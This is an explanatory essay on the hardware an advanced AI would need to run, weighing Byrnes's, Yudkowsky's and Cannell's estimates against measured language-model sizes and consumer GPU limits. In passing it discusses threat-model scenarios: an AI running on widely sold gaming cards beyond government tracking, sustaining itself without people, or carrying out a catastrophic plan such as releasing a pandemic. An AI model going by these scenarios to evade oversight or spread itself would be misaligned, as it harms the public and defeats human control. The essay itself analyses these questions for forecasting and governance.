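# How much computing power a capable AI needs to run, and whether a consumer GPU could supply it

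## What is being asked and which quantities answer it

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set those numbers during training. Anyone with a copy of the model can then run it, which is called inference. Inference requires arithmetic, memory to hold the numbers, and a fast connection between that memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. AI companies do most of their inference in data centres, on chips called accelerators. The graphics card in a gaming PC (a consumer GPU) is closely related to those chips, and many people already run small models on one at home.

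There is much less agreement on how large a machine a really capable AI would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made one of the lowest guesses. In a late 2021 discussion with Ngo about how far better algorithms could stretch existing hardware, he thought that a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent intelligence, at human speed, out of a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, then the company's top gaming card, would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do intellectual work as broadly as people can. Yet some models that anyone can download today fill racks of accelerators. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion learned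 numbers, and the cloud provider Spheron gives the size of its files as 1.56 terabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 65 of them just to hold the model.

All of these figures could be right at once. Yudkowsky was guessing at what is possible in principle, and Byrnes at what people will achieve with some years of work. The size of Kimi K3 is a fact about one existing program.

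### Current, optimised and minimum requirements

The current requirement is what today's software uses. People can measure it, but it is rarely a single number. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Northflank, a cloud company, interprets this as advice for serving the model to many users, not as a minimum. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran the model on 32 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, at a rental price of $64 an hour.

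The optimised requirement is what would suffice after people have spent some time making the software more efficient, so an estimate needs to specify how much time. Byrnes allows three years after the method for building such an AI becomes widely known, and he assumes that the AIs themselves give no appreciable help. Ngo had a decade in mind. Yudkowsky replied that after something like a hundred or a thousand years, human ingenuity might level off at AGI on a home computer from 1995. By January 2023, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered a similar question about the hardware needed five years after the first demonstration of human-parity AI. Their median was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations per second, roughly 3,600 times Byrnes's figure for an RTX 4090.

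The theoretical minimum is the smallest machine that could do the job with the best possible program. The 286 is a guess at this minimum. Nobody knows how to measure the minimum, and it doesn't indicate when anyone could come near it.

For a given task, the minimum requirement cannot exceed the optimised one, which cannot exceed the current one. What a working model needs is therefore an upper limit on all three. But the fact that Kimi K3 does not fit on a gaming card does not show that a better program of equal ability wouldn't fit.

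### What counts as capable, and how fast

The easiest standard to check is whether the AI scores as well on published tests as the best model of a stated date. The date is necessary because a home model that matches the best model of two years ago may be far behind today's best.

Doing a remote professional's job is a different standard. The AI has to do everything an employee does through a computer, over weeks, including the parts nobody wrote down, without a person stepping in to correct the work. A good test score is some evidence that an AI can do this, but well short of proof.

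Byrnes's own threshold is the ability to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. He considers this roughly the level at which an AI could devise and carry out a catastrophic plan, such as releasing a new pandemic. He thinks the models of 2023 fell short of people less in stored knowledge than in the ability to figure out unfamiliar tasks.

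A higher bar may not always mean more hardware. The Metaculus question sets a much lower bar than Byrnes does, yet its median answer is thousands of times higher. Byrnes tentatively suggests that a scaled-up language model might pass the easier test by brute force and be enormous, whereas reaching von Neumann's level would take new ideas, which he expects to make the program far leaner. This is speculation about other people's forecasts, but it does mean that a hardware estimate is hard to interpret unless it comes with both a bar and a stage of optimisation.

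The remaining condition is speed. Almost any computer with enough storage can run almost any program eventually, but an AI that took a year to do a day's work would be of little use. Byrnes's 75% is for human speed. He gives 85% for a gaming PC on sale in 2033, but requires only that it reach at least a fifth of human speed. Typing rate is a poor measure of a language model's speed, because many models write out long workings before they answer. A model that produces 27,000 words of working at 7.5 words per second writes faster than any typist but still takes an hour to reply. It is fairer to compare the time a model takes to finish a task with the time a competent person would need.

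### The quantities

A *parameter*, or weight, is one of the learned numbers in a model. LaMDA, a conversational model that Google described in 2022, has 137 billion. Some models, called mixtures of experts, pass each piece of text through only a few of their many blocks of parameters. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. These are called its *active parameters*.

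A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. It averages about three quarters of an English word, so 27,000 words are about 36,000 tokens.

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and *FLOP/s* is the number of them that a machine does per second. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* sets out a ladder of machines by this measure and by memory:

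| Machine | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 home computer | 25 thousand | 64 kilobytes |
| Cray-1 supercomputer (1975) | 160 million | 8 megabytes |
| Raspberry Pi 4B hobby computer | 13.5 billion | 4 gigabytes |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 73 trillion | 24 gigabytes |
| IBM's Watson (2011) | 80 trillion | 16 terabytes |
| Top-ten supercomputer (2023) | 60,000 trillion | 1,000 terabytes |

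Byrnes gives the RTX 4090 83 trillion, a difference too small to matter for estimates this rough.

*Numerical precision* is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Eight bits make a byte, so a parameter takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4. Engineers often shrink a finished model by storing its parameters in fewer bits (quantization), which loses some accuracy but can reduce the hardware the model needs. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, needs several servers at 16 bits but only one at 8 or 4 bits, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, but the actual files are somewhat larger because they keep part of the model at 16 bits.

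*Video memory*, or VRAM, is the memory on the graphics card, 24 gigabytes in the case of the RTX 4090. LaMDA would need 23 such cards at 32 bits per parameter, or three at 4 bits. A PC also has ordinary memory and a disk, which hold more but deliver data more slowly. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, faster storage in computers generally holds less, and the arithmetic circuits stall when data arrive too late.

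*Memory bandwidth* is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. The RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read all 24 gigabytes of its memory about 40 times each second. But it can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch data. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes, estimated that the GPUs of around 2022 could do up to a thousand low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. A program that uses each byte only once or twice therefore leaves most of the chip idle.

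A language model runs in two phases, and such a chip suits only the first. In *prefill*, the model reads the input and can process many tokens together. If a user pastes in 1,000 tokens, the chip can use each parameter it fetches for hundreds of them. In *decode*, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes through the active parameters. Data centres reduce this repeated reading by batching, which means answering many users at once so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but a person alone with a gaming PC has no other users to share the reading with.

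### Three checks

Whether a card can run a given model at a given speed comes down to three comparisons.

1. Arithmetic: the FLOP needed per token, times the tokens needed per second, must stay below the FLOP/s that the card really achieves.
2. Memory: the parameters, at the chosen precision, must fit in video memory together with the intermediate results that the model stores for the text so far.
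3. Bandwidth: the bytes that the chip must read per token, times the tokens needed per second, must stay below the memory bandwidth.

A card can pass one of these checks by a wide margin and fail another. The RTX 4090 nearly matches Watson, a room-sized computer, in FLOP/s but has about one seven-hundredth of its memory. If a model doesn't fit in the card's memory, the PC can keep the remaining parameters in its ordinary memory, but the card then has to fetch them over a much slower connection, so it fails the bandwidth check instead.

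### Why people want to know

The first of Byrnes's four reasons for asking is whether governments could control AI by tracking chips. They could plausibly keep track of an AI that needs thousands of data-centre GPUs, but this would be far harder if a gaming PC were enough. By early 2023, NVIDIA had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes repeats the estimate of about one consumer GPU, but for a kind of AI that nobody has yet invented, not for language models. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system from scratch.

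He also wants to know whether an AI could sustain itself without people. It would have to use robots to keep the electricity on and make new chips, which is very hard to imagine if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs to run it.

Another question is whether human-level AI is affordable at all. Some people argue that it will never arrive because the computing would cost too much or run into physical limits. OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* is a recent example, arguing from what it calls the physical reality of computation. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) replies that software leaves much of today's chips unused, and that designing the two together could bring another factor of ten. Kimi K3's $64 an hour is in the range of a well-paid professional's wage, and the same machines can serve many users. This counts against the pessimists' argument about cost, but it does not answer their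 doubt that models of this sort will reach human level.

Byrnes's last reason concerns hardware already in circulation. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone writes the software. (Usage varies, and *Taboo compute overhang* advises writers to define the phrase or avoid it.) *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an essay from April 2024, estimates how many copies of an AI its training cluster could run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100 GPUs. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second from a model of that size, summed over all users. If each copy needs 40 tokens per second, one chip supports 50 copies and the cluster supports 1.2 million. The essay assumes the same ratios will hold for an AGI. If each copy instead needed 32 chips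 to itself, the cluster would run 750 copies.

Some people conclude from the overhang argument that it is safer to invent AGI early, while there are fewer chips for it to spread to. Byrnes thinks this is a weak argument if he is right about the RTX 4090, because the chips have already been sold.

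## Judging how far better algorithms could lower the requirement

### The 286 and the 1995 home computer

Intel's fastest 286 ran at 12.5 million clock cycles per second and took at least 13 cycles to multiply two whole numbers, so it could do about a million multiplications a second. Reasoning from the human brain, Byrnes puts a ceiling of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on what a human-level AI would need, which is a hundred million times higher. For Yudkowsky's guess about the 286 to be right, the brain, or at least the part of its work that counts as thinking, would have to be wasteful on that scale. Ngo had mentioned an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold gain from better algorithms in seven years. At that pace, a hundred-million-fold gain would take 34 years, but the estimate was for the computing needed to train one kind of image classifier, and nobody knows how long such a pace can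 last.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is wasteful. Jacob Cannell, who disagrees with him, quotes his reasoning in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the molecule cells use for energy, may be close to the best efficiency that physics allows, but it has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve. Neurons are younger, and the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit. The human capacity for general reasoning is far younger still, so Yudkowsky expects the brain's software to fall well short of its maximum too. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it doesn't establish how much. The half-million figure also measures energy per operation, whereas a better algorithm would have to reduce the number of operations.

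Cannell replies that brains have had to be efficient because they are so slow. A neuron fires a few hundred times a second at most, so a person who recognises a face in a fraction of a second does it in a few dozen consecutive steps. He concludes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. One reader objected that an AI can add hardware, which may be true in a data centre but doesn't help someone limited to a 286 processor.

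Byrnes relays a more concrete objection about live video. A program that processes live video has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. A small picture of 320 by 240 pixels, at 25 frames a second, comes to 1.9 million pixels per second, which leaves the 286 between six and seven clock cycles per pixel, too few for a single multiplication.

The objection is weaker than it looks because a good program would not process every pixel equally. Vision software for slow machines often sampled the pixels to find the object of interest, then examined only the area around it. If the program samples one pixel in 16, the 286 has about 100 cycles for each sampled pixel. Human eyes similarly see sharply only in a small patch at the centre of view. Yudkowsky had also allowed that his 286 might have less fine motor control than a person, and an AI that works only with text needs no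 video.

Memory is a harder limit, because a 286 can address at most 16 megabytes whatever algorithm it runs. That is enough for about sixteen long books as plain text, or perhaps fifty with good compression. Byrnes has a hunch that the world is too complicated for anyone to do what people do with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes work out a fact instead of storing it, but he thinks the 286 is too slow for that to make up the difference. A disk could hold more, but the program would spend much of its time waiting for data.

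The claim about a 1995 home computer is less extreme, but mostly because the machine was faster. A typical one had a processor running at around 100 million cycles per second, which eases the pixel problem, but its 8 or 16 megabytes of memory were no more than the 286 could address. One commenter on Byrnes's post defends the idea by noting that the genome of *Pelagibacter ubique*, a very simple bacterium, has 1.3 million base pairs, so such a computer could hold all of it, along with a simple model of the atoms in the bacterium's largest protein. The commenter suggests that this might be enough for an AI to design better hardware and move to it. But storing a design is much easier than finding one, and an AI that had moved to better hardware would be weak evidence of what the old machine could run.

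So Yudkowsky's claim is unproven, and the memory limit makes it doubtful for a 286. Byrnes doesn't pursue it further. If an RTX 4090 is enough, he thinks it makes no practical difference whether a far weaker machine would be too.

### Chess and the insect brain

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a more modest case for small machines in a 2018 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He recalled that people used to think chess took all of a person's intelligence, but it turned out that something much smaller than an insect's brain can play it much better than any human.

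Byrnes checked this roughly. He thinks a network like the one in AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, has fewer than 50 million parameters, based on other people's guesses of 23 million and 46 million. A honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses (connections between neurons). The comparison holds for size but is less clear for the amount of arithmetic, because AlphaZero ran its network on tens of thousands of positions every second.

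Chess shows that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to the computing power it requires, but it is much weaker evidence about science. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program needs no information beyond the board. It can also play millions of games against itself, with each result available immediately. A scientist has to know a great deal about the world and often waits months for a result. Christiano accepts that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but says it is unclear how much better. He finds it conceivable that an intelligence no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both.

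A crow has roughly a fiftieth as many neurons as a person. If Christiano's conjecture were true and computation were proportional to the number of neurons, Byrnes's ceiling would fall to about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. An RTX 4090 would easily exceed that, but a 286 would still be about two million times too slow.

### Byrnes's estimate of the arithmetic

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* takes the brain's computation as an upper bound, because a program that did what the brain does would not have to compute more than the brain does. People disagree about how far below that bound a program could go. Some expect AI to become far more efficient than the brain, since evolution barely selected for the ability to write code or invent technology. Others expect AI to stay far less efficient for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with fine-tuned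 machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce.

Byrnes mostly rejects the pessimistic view because he thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. But he only partly agrees with the optimists. He thinks leaving out functions such as smell might halve the computing power needed, and when people propose a better design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or has something better. He sees more room for savings in the change from neurons to chips. Neurons pass on signals so slowly that he regards the whole cerebellum, which has half the brain's neurons, as a workaround for the delay.

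The calculation begins with spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another through synapses. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computing power is Byrnes's starting point, estimates that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes pass through synapses per second. Byrnes lowers the top of the range to 10<sup>14</sup>. The higher figure assumes 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, which he traces to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds several numbers up at once and gives all neurons the thousands of synapses that only certain types have. He prefers 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. He also thinks the evidence favours one spike every ten seconds for an average synapse, not one every second. Together, his two preferred values give 10<sup>13</sup> spikes per second, a tenth of his upper limit.

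The next step is to estimate how much computation each spike takes. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP, and Byrnes uses 1. Some support for his figure comes from a paper that models how the main neurons of the cortex combine their inputs. In Byrnes's simplified version of the model, synapses sit in clusters of about ten. If all ten in a cluster receive a spike at the same moment, they set off a larger pulse, and any one cluster can do this on its own. A chip can imitate this with simple AND and OR operations, which would take much less than 1 FLOP per spike. Byrnes calls the paper suggestive and strongly suspects that neurons do other things as well.

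Others estimate that each synapse needs far more computation. A commenter who works on inference hardware argues that a chip has to do a multiplication and an addition for each synapse, because a synapse scales the signal it receives. He assumes 68 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each and updates every connection 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, which comes to 6.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. That update rate accounts for most of the gap between his estimate and Byrnes's. Davidad, another AI researcher, argues for the equivalent of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which comes to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.

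Byrnes then allows for a further saving of perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he is giving no justification for the number. He reasons that programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. By analogy, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer.

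In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, PCs running at 25 megahertz ran imperfect versions that were obviously the same games. Another program, which imitates very old games transistor by transistor, could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC available in 2011.

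The Super Nintendo example doesn't support Byrnes's factor of 100 for the brain, even though the clock speeds the two emulators needed differ by a similar factor, 120. His 1 FLOP per spike already leaves out nearly everything a neuron does except passing on a signal, so it resembles the rough emulator more than the perfect one, and he may be counting part of the same reduction twice. The people who wrote the rough emulators also knew what the console was doing, and nobody yet knows what the brain is doing in that sense.

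His ceiling of 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s doesn't depend on the discount, because it is the top of his own range at 1 FLOP per spike. The discount lowers that range to between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, well below the ceiling, and an RTX 4090 can supply far more than that. Without the discount, the card's 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s falls slightly short of the top of the range, and real programs rarely reach a card's rated speed. With Carlsmith's highest values at both steps, the requirement is 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards.

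### How much a person has stored

If an AI needed one byte for each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, it would occupy 100 terabytes and fill the memory of about 4,200 RTX 4090s. Byrnes thought in 2023 that the information an adult has learned would take up about ten thousand times less space, perhaps 10 gigabytes or less.

He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters. He guessed that it would compress to 100 gigabytes without much loss, and that it contained about 100 times as much knowledge as any one person has of subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. From brain scans and the effects of injuries, he estimated that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such information. If the rest is equally dense, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes.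 As a check, he calculated that this would mean permanently learning 100 bits every second for 25 years, which struck him as rather high. He doubts that sight, hearing and movement take up far more, because AI models already do these things at least decently and he believes they would all compress to less than a gigabyte.

The factor of 100 between GPT-3 and a person is only a guess, and Byrnes says he is open to arguments that it is far off. The commenter hold_my_fish made a more basic objection, that the calculation is circular because it starts from the assumption that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level use of language requires. How much storage such ability requires is the very thing Byrnes was trying to find out.

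Byrnes also has to explain why a brain would use 100 trillion synapses to store 100 billion bits. In the visual cortex, he says, hundreds of thousands of small patches each cover a small part of the visual field, and each has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas an image-recognition program can learn it once and use the same parameters everywhere. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex. For the rest, he points out that synapses compute as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

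In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the figure of 10 gigabytes. Another commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, had reminded him of people with exceptional memories such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 books, possibly 12,000, almost word for word. Zarncke says that tests put Peek's recall above 95%. At a megabyte per book, 9,000 books take up 9 gigabytes. Byrnes thought that good compression might reduce this to 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which compress badly, and he may have stored more about each page than its words. Byrnes therefore felt more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes.

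Peek's library could take up a third or more of 10 gigabytes, which undermines the idea that 10 was a safe upper limit, though the library does not itself amount to 100. Peek's memory may also be a poor guide to what an AI would need. Zarncke recalls that Peek made few connections between the things he read until later in life, and wonders whether a mind has to give up some recall to gain understanding.

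### What the correction does to the claim

The change from 10 to 100 gigabytes matters quite a lot for the claim about one RTX 4090, although Byrnes says it makes little difference because he had already left some room. Ten gigabytes fit in the card's 24, and at about 1,000 gigabytes per second the card can read all 10 about 100 times a second. Byrnes allows about 0.3 seconds for a thought, so the AI could consult all its knowledge about 30 times per thought.

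A hundred gigabytes would not fit on one 24-gigabyte card and would take five. A single card with the same bandwidth and enough memory could read them ten times a second, or three times per thought. Five cards could read them about 50 times a second, because each could read its own share at the same time, but that is not the machine Byrnes was describing. The 100 gigabytes are an upper limit, so a person's true total might still be under 24, but the correction doesn't make that likely, and Peek was a reason to doubt it.

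The claim could still be true if people use only a small part of what they know at any moment. Byrnes had made this argument before the correction. He imagines someone looking at a painting who recalls a silly drawing from school only after a friend mentions it. If the brain searched its entire memory several times a second, nobody would need such reminders. So perhaps only a small part of an AI's knowledge has to be in fast memory, and the rest can stay in the PC's ordinary memory until it is needed. The inference engineer suggested something similar, an AI made of many specialised networks that loads the ones it needs and pauses while it switches. Whether this works depends on the program. In a mixture of experts, the active parameters can change with every token, so the card would have to keep fetching more.

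Researchers have since measured how much information today's language models store per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies so that they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they had seen each fact around a thousand times. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter when each parameter took up 16 bits or more.

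By these measures GPT-3 could hold between 44 and 79 gigabytes of knowledge, so Byrnes's guess of 100 was not far off. The measurements don't test his other guess, that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, but they show that 10 gigabytes of knowledge can take up more than 10 gigabytes of memory. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a model needs 40 billion parameters to store that much, and these occupy 40 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them would take two RTX 4090s, and 100 gigabytes of knowledge would take 17. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would use more memory, because the model would need about 114 billion of them, or 57 gigabytes. Byrnes is counting on an algorithm that nobody has invented yet, which might store knowledge more compactly. It could improve on the 8-bit models by at most a factor of four, because every bit of memory would then hold a bit of knowledge.

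Byrnes's other correction distinguishes the information a system stores from its capacity to store it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on a single token has a vast capacity but stores almost no information. He came to think that spare capacity matters for learning. A brain may keep track of an enormous number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case enough evidence gradually accumulates to take one seriously. This would explain why engineers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Once the large model has finished learning, they can discard the false hypotheses.

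If an AI could discard hypotheses after training, running it could take much less memory than training it. But Byrnes also thinks that a real AGI would have to keep learning while it works, so it couldn't discard them. He guesses that it would need the full set less than 1% of the time and could otherwise rely on a small, compressed store of its beliefs. The full set might then sit in slower memory. He says this reasoning made him wonder whether memory bandwidth was a serious constraint after all.

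### Cannell's objection

Cannell had already criticised a draft of the post. In comments under the published version, he accepts Byrnes's estimate of about 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic spikes per second but argues that a GPU cannot process them as fast as its rated speed suggests.

A GPU reaches that speed only when it multiplies large grids of numbers (matrices) with no gaps. The brain's wiring, written as a grid, is mostly gaps, because each neuron connects to only some of those around it. To run it this way, a programmer would fill the gaps with zeros, and the GPU would multiply those too. Cannell estimates that the cortex's grid would have at least ten places for each real synapse, so 10<sup>14</sup> synapses become 10<sup>15</sup> numbers. Updating them 100 times a second takes 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. That is about 1,200 cards at Byrnes's figure for the RTX 4090, or 100 if each card reaches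 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which Cannell considers the maximum. The cerebellum would need even more computation, because its connections are sparser still.

He gets a similar number from memory bandwidth. When a single AI runs alone, the chip uses each number it reads from memory only once. Each operation therefore needs about one byte from memory, and 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second need 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, so the AI needs 100 cards. Batching would not reduce that number for someone who runs a single copy at home. The 100-card estimate covers only reading speed. If each synapse also took up a byte, 100 cards could store only about 2% of them.

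Cannell doesn't accept that a small amount of stored knowledge solves the problem, because he thinks a program that runs efficiently is never also compact. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but the computer has to run the whole network to find out what is at any one point. A tree or lookup table takes far more space, but lets the computer go almost directly to the right entry. On this view, the brain is like the lookup table. Compressing its 10<sup>14</sup> synapses into 10 gigabytes would save memory, but every thought would take more arithmetic.

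One of Byrnes's two answers is that programmers need not copy the wiring. They could replace sets of connected neurons with serial numbers and look them up, or treat a group of 100 neurons that work closely together as a single unit. He guesses that even one useful connection in the brain may involve ten or more synapses. If he is right, programmers would not need most of Cannell's grid, including the zeros. But this depends on how the brain's algorithm works, and Byrnes says he is hazy on the details.

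Byrnes also answers by testing the trade-off. If the brain uses so much space to save arithmetic, it should get far more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact model such as GPT-3 does. He estimates that a tenth of the cortex, running at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for the 0.3 seconds of a thought, uses 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP. He compares this with one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which he puts at 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. By that count, GPT-3 gets ten times as much thinking out of each FLOP as the brain does.

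Cannell corrected the arithmetic by counting about two operations per parameter in a forward pass, which puts the two passes at about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. He thinks the language areas of the brain might use between 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP in the same time. GPT-3's figure lies inside that range, so its advantage disappears. But the brain does not use far fewer operations than GPT-3 either, as it should if its extra size were there to save arithmetic. The comparison is loose, since nobody can say whether a pass through GPT-3 is worth as much as a third of a second of human thought.

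Cannell thinks the brain is so large because it has to learn from little data. He estimates that its language areas learn from at most a hundredth as much text as GPT-3 did. A brain can add synapses more easily than it can add years of experience. Developers of language models have plenty of text but limited memory, so they train smaller models for longer. This explanation is reasonable, but it supports Byrnes's view more than Cannell's. If the brain's size makes up for a shortage of experience, an AI trained on most of the internet might not need to be as large.

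The point about bandwidth is harder to answer. A forward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could do in about four thousandths of a second. At 16 bits, the model's parameters occupy 350 gigabytes, which is more than the card can hold. Even if they fit, the card's memory would need about a third of a second to deliver them. So for a single user, memory bandwidth limits speed far more than arithmetic does. Byrnes would have to rely on his AI being much smaller than GPT-3, or on its using only a small part of its memory most of the time.

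They also disagree about how closely language models resemble the brain. Cannell cites several studies in which language models' internal activity matched people's brain activity when both processed the same sentences. He infers that both carry out mostly the same computation, and that it is therefore fair to compare their sizes. Byrnes replies that two image-recognition networks with different designs would also learn similar features, so scientists who compared only their activity could easily mistake one design for the other.

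### The forecast and the remaining doubts

The estimates so far differ by more than a factor of a thousand when they are converted into RTX 4090s, counting only the resource named in each row:

| What the estimate counts | Amount | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, at Byrnes's 2023 figure | 10 gigabytes | 1 |
| Arithmetic, at Byrnes's ceiling | 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | 1 to 2 |
| Memory, at Byrnes's 2024 figure | 100 gigabytes | 5 |
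| Bandwidth, according to Cannell | 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second | 100 |
| Arithmetic with the gaps filled in, according to Cannell | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| Arithmetic, Metaculus median of January 2023 | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 3,600 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 4,200 |

The Metaculus median is close to the highest estimates, but Byrnes found only one forecaster on the site, Anthony Aguirre, who gave a specific argument for such high numbers. Aguirre appealed to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit. He would be surprised if evolution had not brought neurons to within a couple of orders of magnitude of this limit. If neurons are that efficient, the brain's energy supply would be enough for a huge amount of computation. Byrnes replies that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to move a signal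 from one end to the other, which involves no computation. Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain is half a million times less efficient than the limit also conflicts with Aguirre's view.

Byrnes suggests that, besides the question's lower bar, the median may be high because many forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms before AGI. They made their forecasts before GPT-4 came out. The median is weaker evidence of how much hardware a well-optimised AI would need than Byrnes's or Cannell's argument, because readers can check each step of those arguments.

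Byrnes lists four ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it a few years later. The second is that he, and perhaps everyone else, has overlooked some other consideration. The third is that his argument about memory is confused and he should count synapses after all, in which case an AGI would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory. He thinks the least likely is that people will build AGI from an algorithm full of useless parts and fail to notice which part is essential. He points out that language researchers used the attention mechanism alongside many other components for some time before a 2017 paper showed that they could drop most of the rest, but he expects that somebody would make a similar discovery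 about AGI within three years.

After reading Cannell's criticism of the draft, he lowered his probabilities slightly to the published 75% and 85%. He did not change them in June 2024. Keeping the 75% estimate, which is for a PC with a single RTX 4090, is hard to justify. The new limit on stored information is four times what the card can hold, so the claim now depends more heavily on the AI not using most of its knowledge at any given time. The 85% estimate is safer because it allows for a 2033 gaming PC running the AI at a fifth of human speed.

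Both figures also assume that a new kind of algorithm will appear and that people will quickly make it efficient. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes finds this plausible because he expects the approach that leads to AGI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. If he is right, three years of work by everyone in the field would be ample time to make it run on a gaming PC. He acknowledges that hardly anyone shares this view and that language models have developed very differently. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of AI progress, the same advance takes millions of person-years of research.

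## Counting the arithmetic that today's models do

### Two operations per parameter

An existing language model is much easier to measure than a brain, because anyone with a copy can count its operations. Nearly all of its parameters sit in rectangular grids. A small grid that turns three numbers into two has six parameters. For each of the two outputs, the chip multiplies the three inputs by three parameters and adds each product to a running total, which makes six multiplications and six additions altogether. Larger grids follow the same pattern, so a model that uses each active parameter once per token needs about two operations for each:

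FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The rule leaves out minor steps, such as rescaling numbers between one grid and the next. It applies to both prefill and decode, since the model does the same multiplications to read a token as to write one.

A few models use their parameters more than once per token. Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model described in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), passes each token through the same layers four times. It therefore needs about 2.6 times as many FLOP per token as Qwen3-4B, a conventional model with 4 billion parameters.

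### Mixtures of experts

Each layer of a conventional (dense) model has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier text, and a larger block that processes the result. A mixture of experts replaces the larger block with many blocks, called experts. A small grid called the router scores the experts for each token, and the token passes only through the few with the highest scores. If a layer has 256 experts and the router picks 8, the token uses one thirty-second of the experts' parameters. Every token still passes through the attention part.

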